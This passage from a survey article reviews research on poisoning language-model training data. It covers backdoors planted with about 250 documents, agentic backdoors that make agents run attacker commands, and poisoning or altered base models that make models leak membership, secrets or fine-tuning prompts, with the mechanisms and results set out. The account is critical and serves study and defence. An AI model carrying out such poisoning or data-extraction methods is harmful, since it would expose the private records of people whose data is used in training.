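| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

If attackers need only a fixed number of documents, a larger training set doesn't make poisoning harder. By contrast, poisoning a fixed percentage, such as 0.1% of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens, would take about 3.5 million documents. Larger training sets may even help attackers, since developers who need more text have to take it from more places. However, nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough for a dataset like Olmo 3's, which is more than 20 times larger than the largest one in the experiment.

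The AI company Anthropic, whose researchers worked on the study, points out that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any page into the training data. Someone who could guarantee that one page was included could make it longer. The fixed count therefore matters most for attackers with weak access, such as people posting comments, who might get a few hundred documents in but could never supply a thousandth of the web.

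### The same pattern in other settings

To check that the result wasn't specific to gibberish, Souly and colleagues took a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples between 0.1% and 5%, and the number of them again mattered far more than the share. The model needed more poisoned examples when many were packed into the same training step, perhaps because it has to adjust its weights a certain number of separate times, though an outsider's documents would normally be spread across steps.

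They then poisoned fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a public chat model, learned to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. The researchers fitted a curve to these results in which the hundredfold increase adds only three or four poisoned examples for a given success rate, though they caution that other curves would fit too. GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, learned the German switch with a success rate above 80% from 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whatever the size of the dataset. The number needed depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the weights. In the smallest dataset, it ranged from 20 at the highest rate to 90 at the lowest. *SilentCall* (2026) found in 161 fine-tuning runs that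 the number of poisoned examples also matters more than their share of the data for backdoors in agents.

### Whether poison survives later training

Developers keep training a model after pretraining, which can weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining the German-switching model on clean text, the backdoor faded slowly. In the Llama experiments, they put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning and followed it with 100,000 clean examples, which brought the success rate close to zero. They also imitated safety training by teaching poisoned models to answer German questions in English. About 100 examples cut the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 nearly eliminated it in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. This test favoured the defender because the training targeted the exact behaviour the attacker had planted, which developers can only do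 for behaviours they have thought of.

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) had already tested pretraining poison against a more ordinary training sequence. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Poison made up 0.1% of these, or 100 million tokens, nearly 240 times as many as in 250 of Souly's documents. It took the form of conversations between a user and an assistant. They then fine-tuned the models on clean conversations and gave them preference training for helpfulness and safety.

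The attack that made the model produce gibberish survived best, with gibberish appearing in up to 100% of triggered replies. It also survived when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. Planted preferences, such as favouring one brand of printer, survived too, and they need no trigger. A backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests did not survive. Its trigger still changed the model's writing, often making it incoherent, but did not make the model measurably less safe.

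The researchers also used poisoned conversations to teach the model to repeat its context, meaning the conversation text it has been given so far, whenever the trigger appeared. They scored each reply by how much of the prompt it reproduced in the right order, and took the best of ten replies. After all the clean training, poisoned models with more than a billion parameters leaked more than clean models did when given a hand-written request designed to extract the prompt. The 604-million-parameter model leaked slightly less. In a real product, the context may include a company's confidential instructions or a customer's documents. But the test used ordinary task instructions, not secrets, and the model repeated them only to the person in the conversation, so an outsider would still need a way to read the reply.

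Two studies from 2026 have conflicting results on whether larger models are safer from poisoning. Graf and colleagues used poisoned data to make models with up to 1.3 billion parameters favour one company over its competitors. With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, the largest base model chose the attacker's preferred company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Fine-tuning reduced the difference to 2.6 points. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect after fine-tuning, while the two largest kept less than 15%, so this kind of poisoning was less persistent in larger models.

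Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite for a triggered action. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents that run commands on a computer, using only clean data for fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The poison was meant to make the agents run a command chosen by the attacker. With 0.1% poison and a trigger that occurs naturally in users' requests, the attack worked at least once in 32 tries on 13.1% of prompts for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. Documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose worked much better than sample conversations, which reached only 3.2% in the largest model. This suggests that earlier studies may have understated what pretraining poison can do because they used the conversation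 format.

The difference may depend on the kind of behaviour, because ordinary fine-tuning includes many questions and answers that could shift a general preference back towards normal but rarely contains an attacker's trigger. No study has tested this explanation directly.

### Is the threat practical?

He and colleagues argue that research has exaggerated the danger. They say researchers usually assume that attackers can get at the training data without showing how, although developers keep much of it private, filter web text heavily and supervise the people who write fine-tuning examples. They add that an attacker who poisons one stage has no control over the later ones, which can overwrite or dilute the effect. Their position paper reports no experiments of its own.

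Their first point holds up best for data that a developer commissions and checks itself. Later evidence contradicts it for web text. Filters check the form of a page, and both planted comments and deliberately faulty code have passed through them. But access to training data is harder to get than some researchers have suggested. Zhang, Rando and colleagues defended their 0.1% poisoning rate by calculating that timed Wikipedia edits could poison 0.27% of the original OLMo data. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of that data. It now makes up 0.067% of documents, so the same calculation gives about 0.004%.

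Diluting poisoned data with more clean text made little difference in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. Later training stages can remove a backdoor, but not reliably. Developers now also add a round of training on carefully chosen text after the main pretraining, as with Olmo 3, and Hu and colleagues note that nobody knows how well poison survives it.

No published experiment has taken an attack from a public web page through to a finished commercial model. In the training experiments, researchers put the poisoned data straight into the dataset. Results from different steps are also hard to combine. Graf and colleagues use 250 pages as the attacker's target, but 250 of their planted comments would contain far less poisoned text than 250 of Souly's documents, because the comments averaged 37.5 words and the documents averaged 1,680 tokens.

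The figure of 250 documents is for making models that had received no fine-tuning produce gibberish. Behaviours more useful to an attacker seem to need more poison. When Hu and colleagues cut their poison to 2,500 documents (about 500,000 tokens) and used a rare trigger that the attacker has to plant, the finished agent ran the command at least once in 32 tries on only 1.4% of prompts. That result comes from a single training run, and another run with twenty times as much poison had a lower rate, 0.8%, so the smallest amount that works reliably is still unknown.

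## Poisoned training data that makes a model reveal other people's records

An attacker who can add records to a training set may be able to use them to learn about other people's records in it. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) showed this for membership inference, training-data extraction and attribute inference, in which the attacker knows most of a person's record and works out a missing detail. The attacker in the paper adds examples once, before training starts, and can then only query the finished model.

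### Making one record matter more

Suppose an attacker has a copy of someone's record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. The attacker needs to widen the difference between a model trained with the original record and one trained without it. Adding many more copies of the record would not help, because the model would then memorise it whether or not the original was there.

An attacker can make this difference complete with a very simple model. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a photo by finding the *k* most similar photos in its training data and choosing their most common label. If *k* is 3 and the target photo is labelled "ship", the attacker adds one exact copy labelled "ship", another labelled "plane", and a slightly altered copy labelled "plane". If the original was in the training data, the three closest photos are the original and the two exact copies, so "ship"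 wins by two votes to one. If it wasn't, the three closest photos are all the attacker's, and "plane" wins by two to one.

Tramèr and colleagues used a rougher version of the idea for neural networks, which don't count votes. They added several copies of the target photo, all with the same wrong label, which trained the model to assign that label to the photo. If the original is also in the training data, its correct label conflicts with the copies and produces a large loss, which training reduces by shifting the weights. The copies therefore make the model's loss on the photo depend much more on whether the original was in the training data.

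In one experiment, the target was a photo of a ship. Without poisoning, the model was at least 99.98% confident in the correct label whether or not it had trained on the photo. With 16 mislabelled copies in the training data, its confidence in the correct label was between 0.4% and 28.5% if it had also trained on the original, and never above 2.4% if it hadn't. A confidence of 10% would therefore reveal that the model had trained on the original photo.

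### The membership test

The attacker has to know what confidence to expect in each case. One way to find out is to train **shadow models**, which are the attacker's own imitations of the real model. The attacker trains them on similar data, includes the target record for half of them, and adds the same poison to all of them. For each one, the attacker computes a score

*s* = log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

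where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the record's correct label. This scale spreads out probabilities close to 0 or 1. The scores of the models trained with the record form a rough bell curve with mean μ_in and standard deviation σ_in. The scores of the others form a second curve, with μ_out and σ_out. The attacker then computes the score of the real model and compares the heights of the two curves at that point:

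Λ(*s*) = *N*(*s*; μ_in, σ_in²) / *N*(*s*; μ_out, σ_out²)

Here *N* is the height of the bell curve. Λ is the likelihood ratio, so a value of 100 means the score is 100 times as likely if the record was in the training data. The attacker concludes that the record was included if Λ is above a chosen threshold.

The threshold sets the false positive rate. Suppose both curves have a standard deviation of 1 and their means are 1 apart. To wrongly flag only 0.1% of records that weren't in the training data, the attacker has to ignore any score less than 3.09 above μ_out. Only 1.8% of models trained with the record score that high, so the test almost always misses it. If poisoning moves the means 3 apart, the same threshold detects the record in 46% of the models trained with it, and a score 3.2 above μ_out gives a likelihood ratio of about 164. Poisoning lowers the model's confidence whether or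 not it was trained on the record, but the test depends only on the distance between the curves relative to their widths.

### Results for photos and personal attributes

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a public set of 50,000 small photos in ten classes. Tramèr and colleagues trained 128 models, each on a random half of the photos, and tried to tell which of 250 target photos each model had trained on. They treated each model in turn as the victim and the others as shadow models. Without poison, the test caught 7% of the target photos that were in the training data, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. One mislabelled copy of each target multiplied this rate by 1.75, and eight copies raised it to 59%. The eight copies of one target made up about 0.03% of a model's training data. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, poisoning raised the detection rate from 22% to 69%.

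These differences matter when an attacker tests many people. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 people were in the training data. Without poison, the CIFAR-10 test flagged 24% of non-members when it was set to find half of the members, so the attacker would name 50 people correctly and 216 wrongly. With poison, the false positive rate for finding half of the members was 0.05%, so the attacker would name less than one person wrongly on average.

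Poisoning made the hardest photos much easier to detect. Without it, the test detected the hardest 5% only 0.1% of the time, no better than guessing. Adding four mislabelled copies of each photo raised this to 43%. Unusual photos, such as those that already had a wrong label, were easy to detect without poisoning, and their detection rate changed little. People therefore can't rely on having an ordinary record to protect them. Poisoning also reduced the computation the attack needed. With 16 copies, the attacker could use one cutoff for every photo, train no shadow models, and still detect 43%.

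The attacker needs the target record, or something close to it, before training begins. Using a similar-looking photo instead of the exact one reduced the detection rate by a factor of less than 1.6. The attacker learns only whether the record was in the training data. That can be sensitive, as it is for the patient in the HIV trial, but the experiment tested photos of ships, horses and other everyday things.

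An attacker who supplies a large share of the data doesn't need to choose targets. Tramèr and colleagues considered two parties, such as two hospitals, that pool their records to train a model. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, one party gave all of its 12,500 photos the same label. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the share of the other party's photos that the test identified as training data rose from 9% to 16%. Cryptographic methods let parties train together without showing each other their data, but they don't prevent this attack, because the dishonest party follows the procedure and only supplies bad data.

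Their attribute inference experiment used the Adult dataset, which contains demographic details of 48,842 people. The model was trained to predict whether each person earned more than $50,000. The attacker knew a person's whole record except for gender and compared the model's loss on the two possible versions. To strengthen the signal, the attacker added mislabelled copies of both versions to the training data. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the test correctly identified 30% of the women when 16 copies were added, compared with 1% for an earlier attack without poison.

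Without poison, this earlier attack did worse than guessing gender from the person's other details, so the model seemed to reveal nothing extra about the people it had trained on. With four or more poisoned copies, the attack did better than guessing, so poisoning created a leak that ordinary queries hadn't found. The data was realistic, but an attacker who already knows someone's job, education and income bracket gains little by learning their gender.

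### Extracting a secret number

To test extraction, Tramèr and colleagues trained small versions of the language model GPT-2 on about 3 million tokens of Wikipedia text. They inserted into this text a passage of 125 tokens followed by a random six-digit number. The attacker, who knew the passage, used the model to compute the probability of each of the million possible numbers and ranked them. They compared the results with those from shadow models, because any language model assigns 123456 a higher probability than most other numbers.

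The attacker poisoned the data in two ways. One was to choose the passage that came before the secret number, for example by making it random tokens. A real attacker might do this by designing a form that people fill in, or by messaging someone just before they write down the secret. The other was to add the same passage 64 times with a wrong ending, so that the model became confident in that ending and the true number stood out more. With both methods, the attacker found half of the secrets within 230 guesses, compared with 9,018 without poisoning.

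The paper also measures exposure in bits, defined as log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true secret). A secret ranked 230th among a million candidates has an exposure of about 12 bits out of a possible 20. On average, the two kinds of poison together raised exposure from 7.4 to 11.4 bits. Poison helped only if the attacker knew at least eight tokens of the text just before the number. The secrets were random digits that looked like account numbers, but they appeared in encyclopedia articles, which differ from the documents where people usually write account numbers.

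### Teaching a language model to memorise a type of detail

In that experiment, the attacker had to know the words around one particular secret. *Teach LLMs to Phish* (Panda, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024) tried to train a model to memorise secrets more generally. The attacker adds sentences to the training data in which ordinary text leads up to a made-up number. When the model later trains on private data with a similar structure, it memorises the real number more readily. The attacker then gives the finished model a similar opening and reads the continuation. Unlike in the earlier experiments, the attacker sees only the model's text, not its probabilities.

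Most of the experiments used a 2.8-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family, fine-tuned on emails from the energy company Enron. The emails were real, but the secret was a random 12-digit number in a passage written by GPT-4. In most tests, it appeared twice in the fine-tuning data. An attempt counted as a success only if the model produced all 12 digits, and each result came from at least 100 training runs.

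The researchers never extracted the secret number from a model that had not been poisoned. With 50 poisoned sentences on unrelated subjects, they succeeded about 10% of the time. An attacker who expected the number to follow someone's biography could reach 40% with poison built around a biography of Alexander Hamilton, even though it had little in common with the real passage. If the attacker knew the exact passage, 25 poisoned examples succeeded two-thirds of the time. The success rate also rose as model size increased from 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters.

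The attacker doesn't need the exact passage when querying the finished model. Changing details in the passage, such as the person's name, age and employer, made extraction more successful. The model seems to have linked the number to the passage's general form more than to its exact words.

To imitate poisoning during pretraining, Panda and colleagues started with a model saved about a third of the way through its pretraining. They trained it on 50 poisoned examples, then on clean Wikipedia text, and then on the secret. With 10,000 steps of clean training between the poison and the secret, they could still extract the secret about 30% of the time. When they started from the fully pretrained model, the rate was close to 10%. In these tests, however, the poison contained the exact text that would later come before the secret. When the poison used unrelated sentences, even a short period of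 clean training weakened the attack, so the experiment doesn't show that someone who posts vague biographies online could expose a company's data years later.

Timing also limits the attack. In every experiment, the poison had to come before the secret. In the main test, the model lost the secret within 1,000 further steps of training on clean data. When the researchers planted ten secrets, they could still recover at least one of them more than 20% of the time after 4,000 steps, but none after 10,000. Private details that appear near the end of fine-tuning are therefore the most exposed.

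### Raising the loss around the true value

*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on secrets in standardised records, where the attacker knows everything except one field. For example, a staff file might contain a line with Alice's name followed by her Social Security number. The attacker wants every nearby wrong number to have a high loss after Alice's name. Training on the real line then lowers the loss on the true number, which makes it stand out as the model's most likely answer.

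Training on lines with wrong numbers would normally make those numbers more likely, the opposite of the intended effect. To reverse this, the researchers put a short string of tokens in front of each false line. They chose the string by computing how training on the altered line would change the weights of a similar model. Ordinary training on that line then shifts the weights in roughly the direction that makes the wrong number less likely after Alice's name without the string.

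The experiments covered nine language models with 82 million to 13 billion parameters, using 100 secrets and 100 poisoned examples for each secret. After poisoning, between 54% and 100% of the secrets, depending on the model, had a probability above one half, meaning that an attacker who knew the opening of such a record would see the secret number in most replies. Without poisoning, no more than 1% of the secrets reached that level. With a second version of the attack, which changes the training objective, the figure was at least 99% for every model, but the attacker needs control of the training process.

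The attack achieved these rates under favourable conditions. Training went through the data 20 times, so each secret was repeated. The attacker needed to know the text before the secret and have a substitute model with the same architecture as the victim's. The attack also needed about the right amount of poison. For one Social Security number in a small GPT-2 model, 50 poisoned examples gave the true number a probability of 9%, 100 gave 44%, and 500 or more weakened the attack.

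Al Mamun and colleagues also attacked models that read images, and extracted details from medical forms at similar rates. The forms had the layout of real ones, but the patients and numbers were invented. They claim that the attack can get around differential privacy, but the true number ranked first only in runs with too little noise to provide any formal guarantee.

### Extracting questions from crowdsourced data

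In all of these extraction attacks, the attacker seeks a short secret and can at least guess the text around it. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) asked whether a contributor who knew only the general subject of other people's questions could recover those questions in full. In their scenario, a company fine-tunes a model on questions and answers from the public, and one contributor is dishonest. This person doesn't know which base model the company uses, has never seen the other contributions, and gets only text from the finished model.

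The attacker submits ordinary questions with correct answers, along with exchanges in which someone asks for a question on a topic and the reply is one of those questions. The model learns to respond to such requests with questions from its training data, including other people's. Once the model is available, the attacker requests questions on hundreds of topics and collects the replies. To save effort, the attacker uses a smaller model to judge which topics produce unusual replies and concentrates on those.

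The researchers fine-tuned four models on two datasets, with 5,040 honest examples each time. OpenMathInstruct contains mathematics questions, and AceReason contains mathematics and coding questions. They counted a question as extracted near-verbatim if at least one reply had a similarity to the original above 0.80 for OpenMathInstruct or 0.75 for AceReason. Similarity is based on the number of character edits between the two texts, and 1 is an exact copy. The table gives the share of other people's questions that they extracted.

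| Dataset and model | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned, no poison | 50 poisoned examples | 200 poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMathInstruct, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.51% | 1.84% | 4.55% | 8.12% |
| OpenMathInstruct, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36% | 2.31% | 2.79% | 3.47% |
| OpenMathInstruct, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.04% | 2.38% | 8.84% | 11.3% |
| OpenMathInstruct, Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.46% | 1.85% | 3.15% | 5.21% |
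| AceReason, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.34% | 1.19% | 0.84% | 1.47% |
| AceReason, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00% | 1.90% | 5.85% | 6.86% |
| AceReason, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.26% | 1.84% | 2.28% | 3.35% |
| AceReason, Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.26% | 1.21% | 5.97% | 6.69% |

For Qwen2.5-14B on OpenMathInstruct, 50 poisoned examples, about 1% of the data, raised extraction from 2.38% to 8.84%, or from about 120 questions to about 446. In other settings, extraction rose almost fivefold for Mistral on AceReason but by only about a fifth for Llama on OpenMathInstruct, and it fell for the smaller Qwen model on AceReason. Extraction was low before fine-tuning, so most of the extracted questions came from the fine-tuning data and not from the base model's earlier training.

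As with the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied, the number of poisoned examples seemed to matter more than their share of the training set. When Furukawa and Oprea increased the training set from 2,500 to 10,000 in two of the settings but kept 100 poisoned examples, extraction stayed about the same. More queries increased extraction considerably, and with ten times as many, the attack on the smaller Qwen model recovered 19.31% of the OpenMathInstruct questions. With 100 poisoned examples and the usual number of queries, the attack recovered more near-verbatim questions in all eight settings than a backdoor planted in the base model did.

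### How much an outsider could really recover

The attacker in these tests had an unrealistic advantage because the questions in the poisoned examples came from the same dataset as the questions the attacker was trying to extract. A real contributor would have to find or write questions that closely resembled other people's. The researchers also tested a weaker attacker who talks to a company's chatbot and has it write both the questions and the answers. With 100 poisoned examples, this attacker increased near-verbatim extraction in all eight settings, but only by 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points.

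The attack's success also depends on how the company trains its model. In the main experiments, the model learned to predict both the questions and the answers. When Furukawa and Oprea trained only on the answers, near-verbatim extraction fell to between 0.4% and 1.7% in the four settings they tested, though poison still increased it slightly in three of them. Results also varied on Finance Alpaca, a dataset of general and financial questions, where poison increased extraction for Llama and Mistral but reduced it for both Qwen models. Those questions averaged only 12 tokens, so a model could sometimes produce a matching question by chance.

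The researchers could also compare tens of thousands of replies with the real training questions, which an outsider can't do. They used this advantage when they trained a copy of the company's model, picking the extracted questions closest to the originals and training the copy on those questions and the model's answers. Even so, the copy made with the help of poisoning was only slightly better than one made without it.

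Mathematics and coding questions also differ from medical records because they follow familiar patterns. A model can reconstruct much of their wording from general knowledge, which it can't do with a phone number. The measure of success is also too loose for personal data. In one near-verbatim match printed in the paper, a limit of 3,000 in the original coding problem had become 30. That hardly affects someone copying exercises, but a phone number with the wrong digits is useless. The study shows that a contributor can expose a company's proprietary questions, but it didn't test whether the method would recover names, diagnoses or account numbers from real conversations.

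### Whether filters can find the poison

The poisoned examples are sensible, on-topic questions and answers, which makes them hard to filter out. Furukawa and Oprea mixed 100 of them with 5,040 clean OpenMathInstruct examples and tried four detection methods. Three look for unusual text, and the fourth asks a language model whether each example is suitable for training. They ran the first three on the questions alone, the answers alone and both together, making ten tests in all. Five of the ten detected none of the poisoned examples, and the best had an F1 score of 0.378.

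An F-1 score combines two measures. **Precision** is the share of flagged examples that really are poisoned, and **recall** is the share of poisoned examples that the filter flags. The score is

F-1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if both precision and recall are high. The best filter had a precision of 0.369 and a recall of 0.388. At those rates, it would catch about 39 out of 100 poisoned examples and wrongly flag about 66 clean ones. Accuracy would be misleading because a filter that flagged nothing would still classify about 98% of examples correctly.

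Even 0.378 may overstate how well detection would work in practice, because the researchers set the three text filters to flag 2% of examples, the true share of poison, which a company wouldn't know. On the other hand, all four methods were general-purpose, and none was designed to look for the attack's most regular feature, which is that the same question appears as a question in one example and as an answer in another.

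## Altered base models and training code that capture fine-tuning data

Suppose a clinic downloads a base model, fine-tunes it on messages from its patients, and sells other clinics access to the result. The clinic collected every training example itself, so an attacker who can only contribute data cannot interfere. But a dishonest supplier of the base model or training code can alter the weights or code before the clinic downloads them, then recover some of the patients' messages from the fine-tuned model without access to the clinic's training data.

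The clinic could get an altered model without choosing a suspicious supplier. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2024) point out in *PreCurious* that someone might mistype a model's name and download an attacker's version. An attacker could also break into a repository and replace the genuine model.

The attacker's access to the model after fine-tuning partly determines what they can recover. If the clinic publishes its weights, the attacker has white-box access and can compare each weight with its value before fine-tuning. If the clinic only sells access, the attacker has black-box access, which means sending inputs and reading the outputs. Some services return only text, while others also return the model's probabilities.

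### A unit that records one training example

Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, altered base models so that fine-tuning would write individual training examples into their weights. They did this with units, the small calculations that make up a neural network. A common kind of unit computes

*h* = max(0, *w* · *x* + *b*)

Here *x* is the list of numbers representing the input, and *w* is a list of weights, one for each number. The dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. The bias *b* is another adjustable number. If the total is above zero, the unit is active and outputs the total. Otherwise it outputs zero.

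When an example activates the unit, training changes its weights and bias to reduce the loss. Let *g* be how fast the loss rises as *h* rises, and η the learning rate. Then

change in *w* = −η*g* × *x*

change in *b* = −η*g*

The attacker chose the starting values of *w* and *b*, so white-box access is enough to work out how much each one changed. The attacker doesn't know η*g*, but it is a factor in both changes, so dividing the change in *w* by the change in *b* cancels it and leaves *x*.

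Suppose a patient's record consists of two readings, 0.8 and 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker has set both weights to 1 and the bias to −1.6. The total is 0.8 + 0.9 − 1.6 = 0.1, so the unit is active. If η*g* is 4, the weights change by −3.2 and −3.6 and the bias changes by −4. The attacker divides each weight change by the bias change to recover the readings: −3.2 / −4 = 0.8 and −3.6 / −4 = 0.9.

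Fine-tuning continues for thousands more steps, and later examples could overwrite the record. Feng and Tramèr therefore designed the unit, which they call a data trap, to switch off after one use. In the example, the weights are now −2.2 and −2.6 and the bias is −5.6. Any later readings between 0 and 1 give a negative total, so the unit outputs zero. Small changes to its weights then have no effect on the loss, so training no longer changes them.

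The trap switches off only if *g* is large and positive, so the attacker connects the unit to the model's output through a very large weight. When the unit activates, it overwhelms the rest of the network and pushes the model towards an essentially random class. That class is usually wrong, so training sharply reduces the unit's output. If the class is right, training does the opposite, and the unit keeps activating on later examples until its contents are unreadable. The class is right about 10% of the time with ten classes and about 0.1% of the time with 1,000.

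Training also combines the changes from all the examples in a batch. If two examples in a batch activate the same trap, the division returns a weighted average of them. The attacker therefore sets the bias so that few examples activate each trap. With 10,000 examples in batches of 100, each trap should be activated by more than 0.01% of the examples but far less than 1%. This range is wide enough that the attacker needs only a rough idea of the private data.

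### What the traps recovered

Feng and Tramèr first put 64 traps in a simple classifier and trained it on the CIFAR-10 photos. With ten classes, they could expect to capture at most about 58 images. Most of the images they reconstructed were indistinguishable from the originals.

They then tested ViT-B/32, which classifies images, and BERT, an early language model. Both are transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. A transformer splits its input into pieces, and separate traps might each save one word from a different sentence, so they made groups of traps that respond to successive positions in the same input. These recovered dozens of training examples across several tasks, including recognisable greyscale photos and nearly complete questions, some with stray words at the end.

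According to the paper, the traps lowered the transformers' accuracy. The altered models reached 83% accuracy on a set of photos and 78% on a set of questions. A trap that fails to switch off can ruin a transformer, so the experiments used fewer traps than there were classes. The reported results leave out runs in which the model broke down.

The researchers needed the transformers' weights to recover data from them. With black-box access, they reconstructed an image only from the simple classifier, using fewer than 10,000 queries with arbitrary numerical inputs. A different trap, which responds to one record the attacker already has, needed only black-box access. It made membership inference perfectly accurate, and in models trained with differential privacy it leaked almost as much as the privacy guarantee allows.

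These experiments assume that the company trains all the weights of a classifier. Many companies instead use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. A trap in a frozen layer can't record anything. *From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026), a study of federated learning, describes a related attack that could in theory store thousands of examples. The paper reports that the attack still works when LoRA is applied to the rest of the model, but not when it is applied to the memorising layer. *MineGrad* (2026) recovers fine-tuning data by tampering with both the base model and the LoRA add-on. It is a gradient inversion attack, meaning it reconstructs data from training updates, and a company training on its own would not normally share those updates.

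The age of the models Feng and Tramèr tested is another reason not to assume that data traps would work in a current chatbot. In tests for their survey, Li and colleagues found that weight-editing attacks that had worked on earlier language models had less effect on modern ones.

### Changing the loss on chosen records

An attacker who only wants to know whether particular records were in the fine-tuning data can use a simpler method. Before releasing their base models, Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in a paper also called *Privacy Backdoors*, trained them to have an unusual loss on chosen target records. The attacker must already have the target records, as in *Truth Serum*, but doesn't need to add anything to the company's data.

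For CLIP, a model that matches images with text, they raised the loss on the targets. Fine-tuning then sharply lowers the loss on any target in the company's data, while the others keep a high loss. The attacker trains the base model to minimise

α × (average loss on ordinary data) − (1 − α) × (average loss on the targets)

The minus sign rewards a high loss on the targets. The first term keeps the model useful, and α sets the balance between the two aims.

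This worked poorly for language models, perhaps because it is harder to give them such a high loss. Wen and colleagues therefore changed the minus sign to a plus, so that the model memorised all the targets before release. Fine-tuning reinforces its memory of the targets in the company's data, while the loss on the others rises as the model starts to forget them. In both cases, the attacker looks for a low loss after fine-tuning.

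The table shows the share of targets in the fine-tuning data that the test identified at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Fine-tuning data | Clean base model | Altered base model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photos | 2.6% | 13.1% |
| CIFAR-100 photos | 5.9% | 16.4% |
| ImageNet photos | 18.8% | 50.3% |
| Invented contact details | 24.2% | 96.3% |
| ai4Privacy, a public set of text with personal details | 4.9% | 87.4% |
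| Medical notes with invented patients | 2.4% | 93.3% |

The image models lost less than one percentage point of accuracy after fine-tuning. The language model's loss on ordinary text didn't change for the two sets of personal details. However, the researchers put each personal record into the fine-tuning data ten times, which makes memorisation easier. Their main language model also had only 125 million parameters, though the attack improved detection in models with up to 2.7 billion.

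The attacker needs only some of the finished model's token probabilities. When the service returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, the test still detected 44.8% of the ai4Privacy targets. Fine-tuning with LoRA reduced detection to 32.6%, compared with 2.0% for a clean model trained the same way. The attack also exposed records that the attacker hadn't targeted, with a detection rate of about 66% for other ai4Privacy records of the same kind.

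Liu and colleagues studied an attacker who has similar text but none of the company's records. The attacker adjusts how much of that kind of text the base model has already memorised, then releases the model with ordinary-looking advice on which add-on to use and when to stop training. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, the altered GPT-2 models exposed 8 times as many members of the fine-tuning data as clean models did for Enron emails, 131 times as many for PubMed text and 36 times as many for the Penn Treebank.

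LoRA helps this method because it leaves most of the attacker's weights in place. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) found that comparing a fine-tuned model with its unpoisoned base model, as in the hospital example, strengthens membership inference under LoRA too.

### Unlearning that increases memorisation

Developers use unlearning to make a model forget particular training examples, often by training it to increase its loss on them. In *Forget to Flourish*, Rashid, Liu and colleagues (2024) used unlearning to make a base model memorise more during later fine-tuning.

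The researchers applied unlearning to altered copies of the target records, with some characters or words inserted, deleted or swapped. Training on such copies normally discourages a model from memorizing exact wording, so they reasoned that unlearning the copies would have the opposite effect. They limited how far the loss on ordinary text could rise to keep the model useful.

They tested this by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 on Wikipedia text mixed with ai4Privacy records. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best version of the attack identified 61.6% of the members, compared with 19.2% for a clean model. For news abstracts, the rate rose from 8.2% to 24%.

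The method also made training texts easier to extract. The researchers gave the finished model the first fifth of each of 500 training texts and counted how many it completed correctly. With the altered Llama-2 model, they recovered 177 news abstracts, up from 93 with a clean one, and 32 texts containing personal details, up from 8. LoRA gave much better protection. With it, they recovered 18 abstracts and 5 texts containing personal details from an altered model.

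The effect on the model's usefulness was negligible for the news abstracts, but in the membership test with personal details, perplexity rose by roughly a fifth, from 9.15 to about 11. Rashid and colleagues describe the effect as negligible, but a company that had also fine-tuned a clean copy might notice the increase.

They also tried Wen's method on Llama-2 with news abstracts and found it hardly better than using a clean model, because it made the model memorise members and non-members alike. Wen's high detection rates were for personal details that appeared ten times in the training data, so the two results are compatible. The Llama-2 result suggests that those rates wouldn't apply to ordinary text that appears once.

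### Base models that repeat a company's prompts

In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) removed the attacker's need to know any of the private records or to see more than the text of the finished model's replies. The attacker aims to recover the prompts in the company's fine-tuning data, which can be more valuable than the answers because anyone with the prompts can ask another strong model to answer them. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026.

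Before releasing the model, the attacker trains it to respond to a secret instruction that includes an opening word. The model should reply with a prompt from its training data that begins with that word, or refuse if there is none. The company then fine-tunes the model on the company's own prompts and answers. When the attacker later uses the secret instruction, the model tends to reply with the company's prompts.

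The attack works because common fine-tuning software trains a model to predict the prompts as well as the answers, so the model learns what the company's users write. This normally has little effect on its replies, but the backdoor makes the model write its reply as if it were predicting a user's prompt. The model is not simply repeating a list it learned from the attacker, since more than 99% of the company's prompts were absent from the attacker's training data.

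The researchers checked this by comparing the words likely to follow "Please" in a reply with those likely to follow it in a user's prompt. They used KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. The divergence was 0.61 without the backdoor and 0.11 with it.

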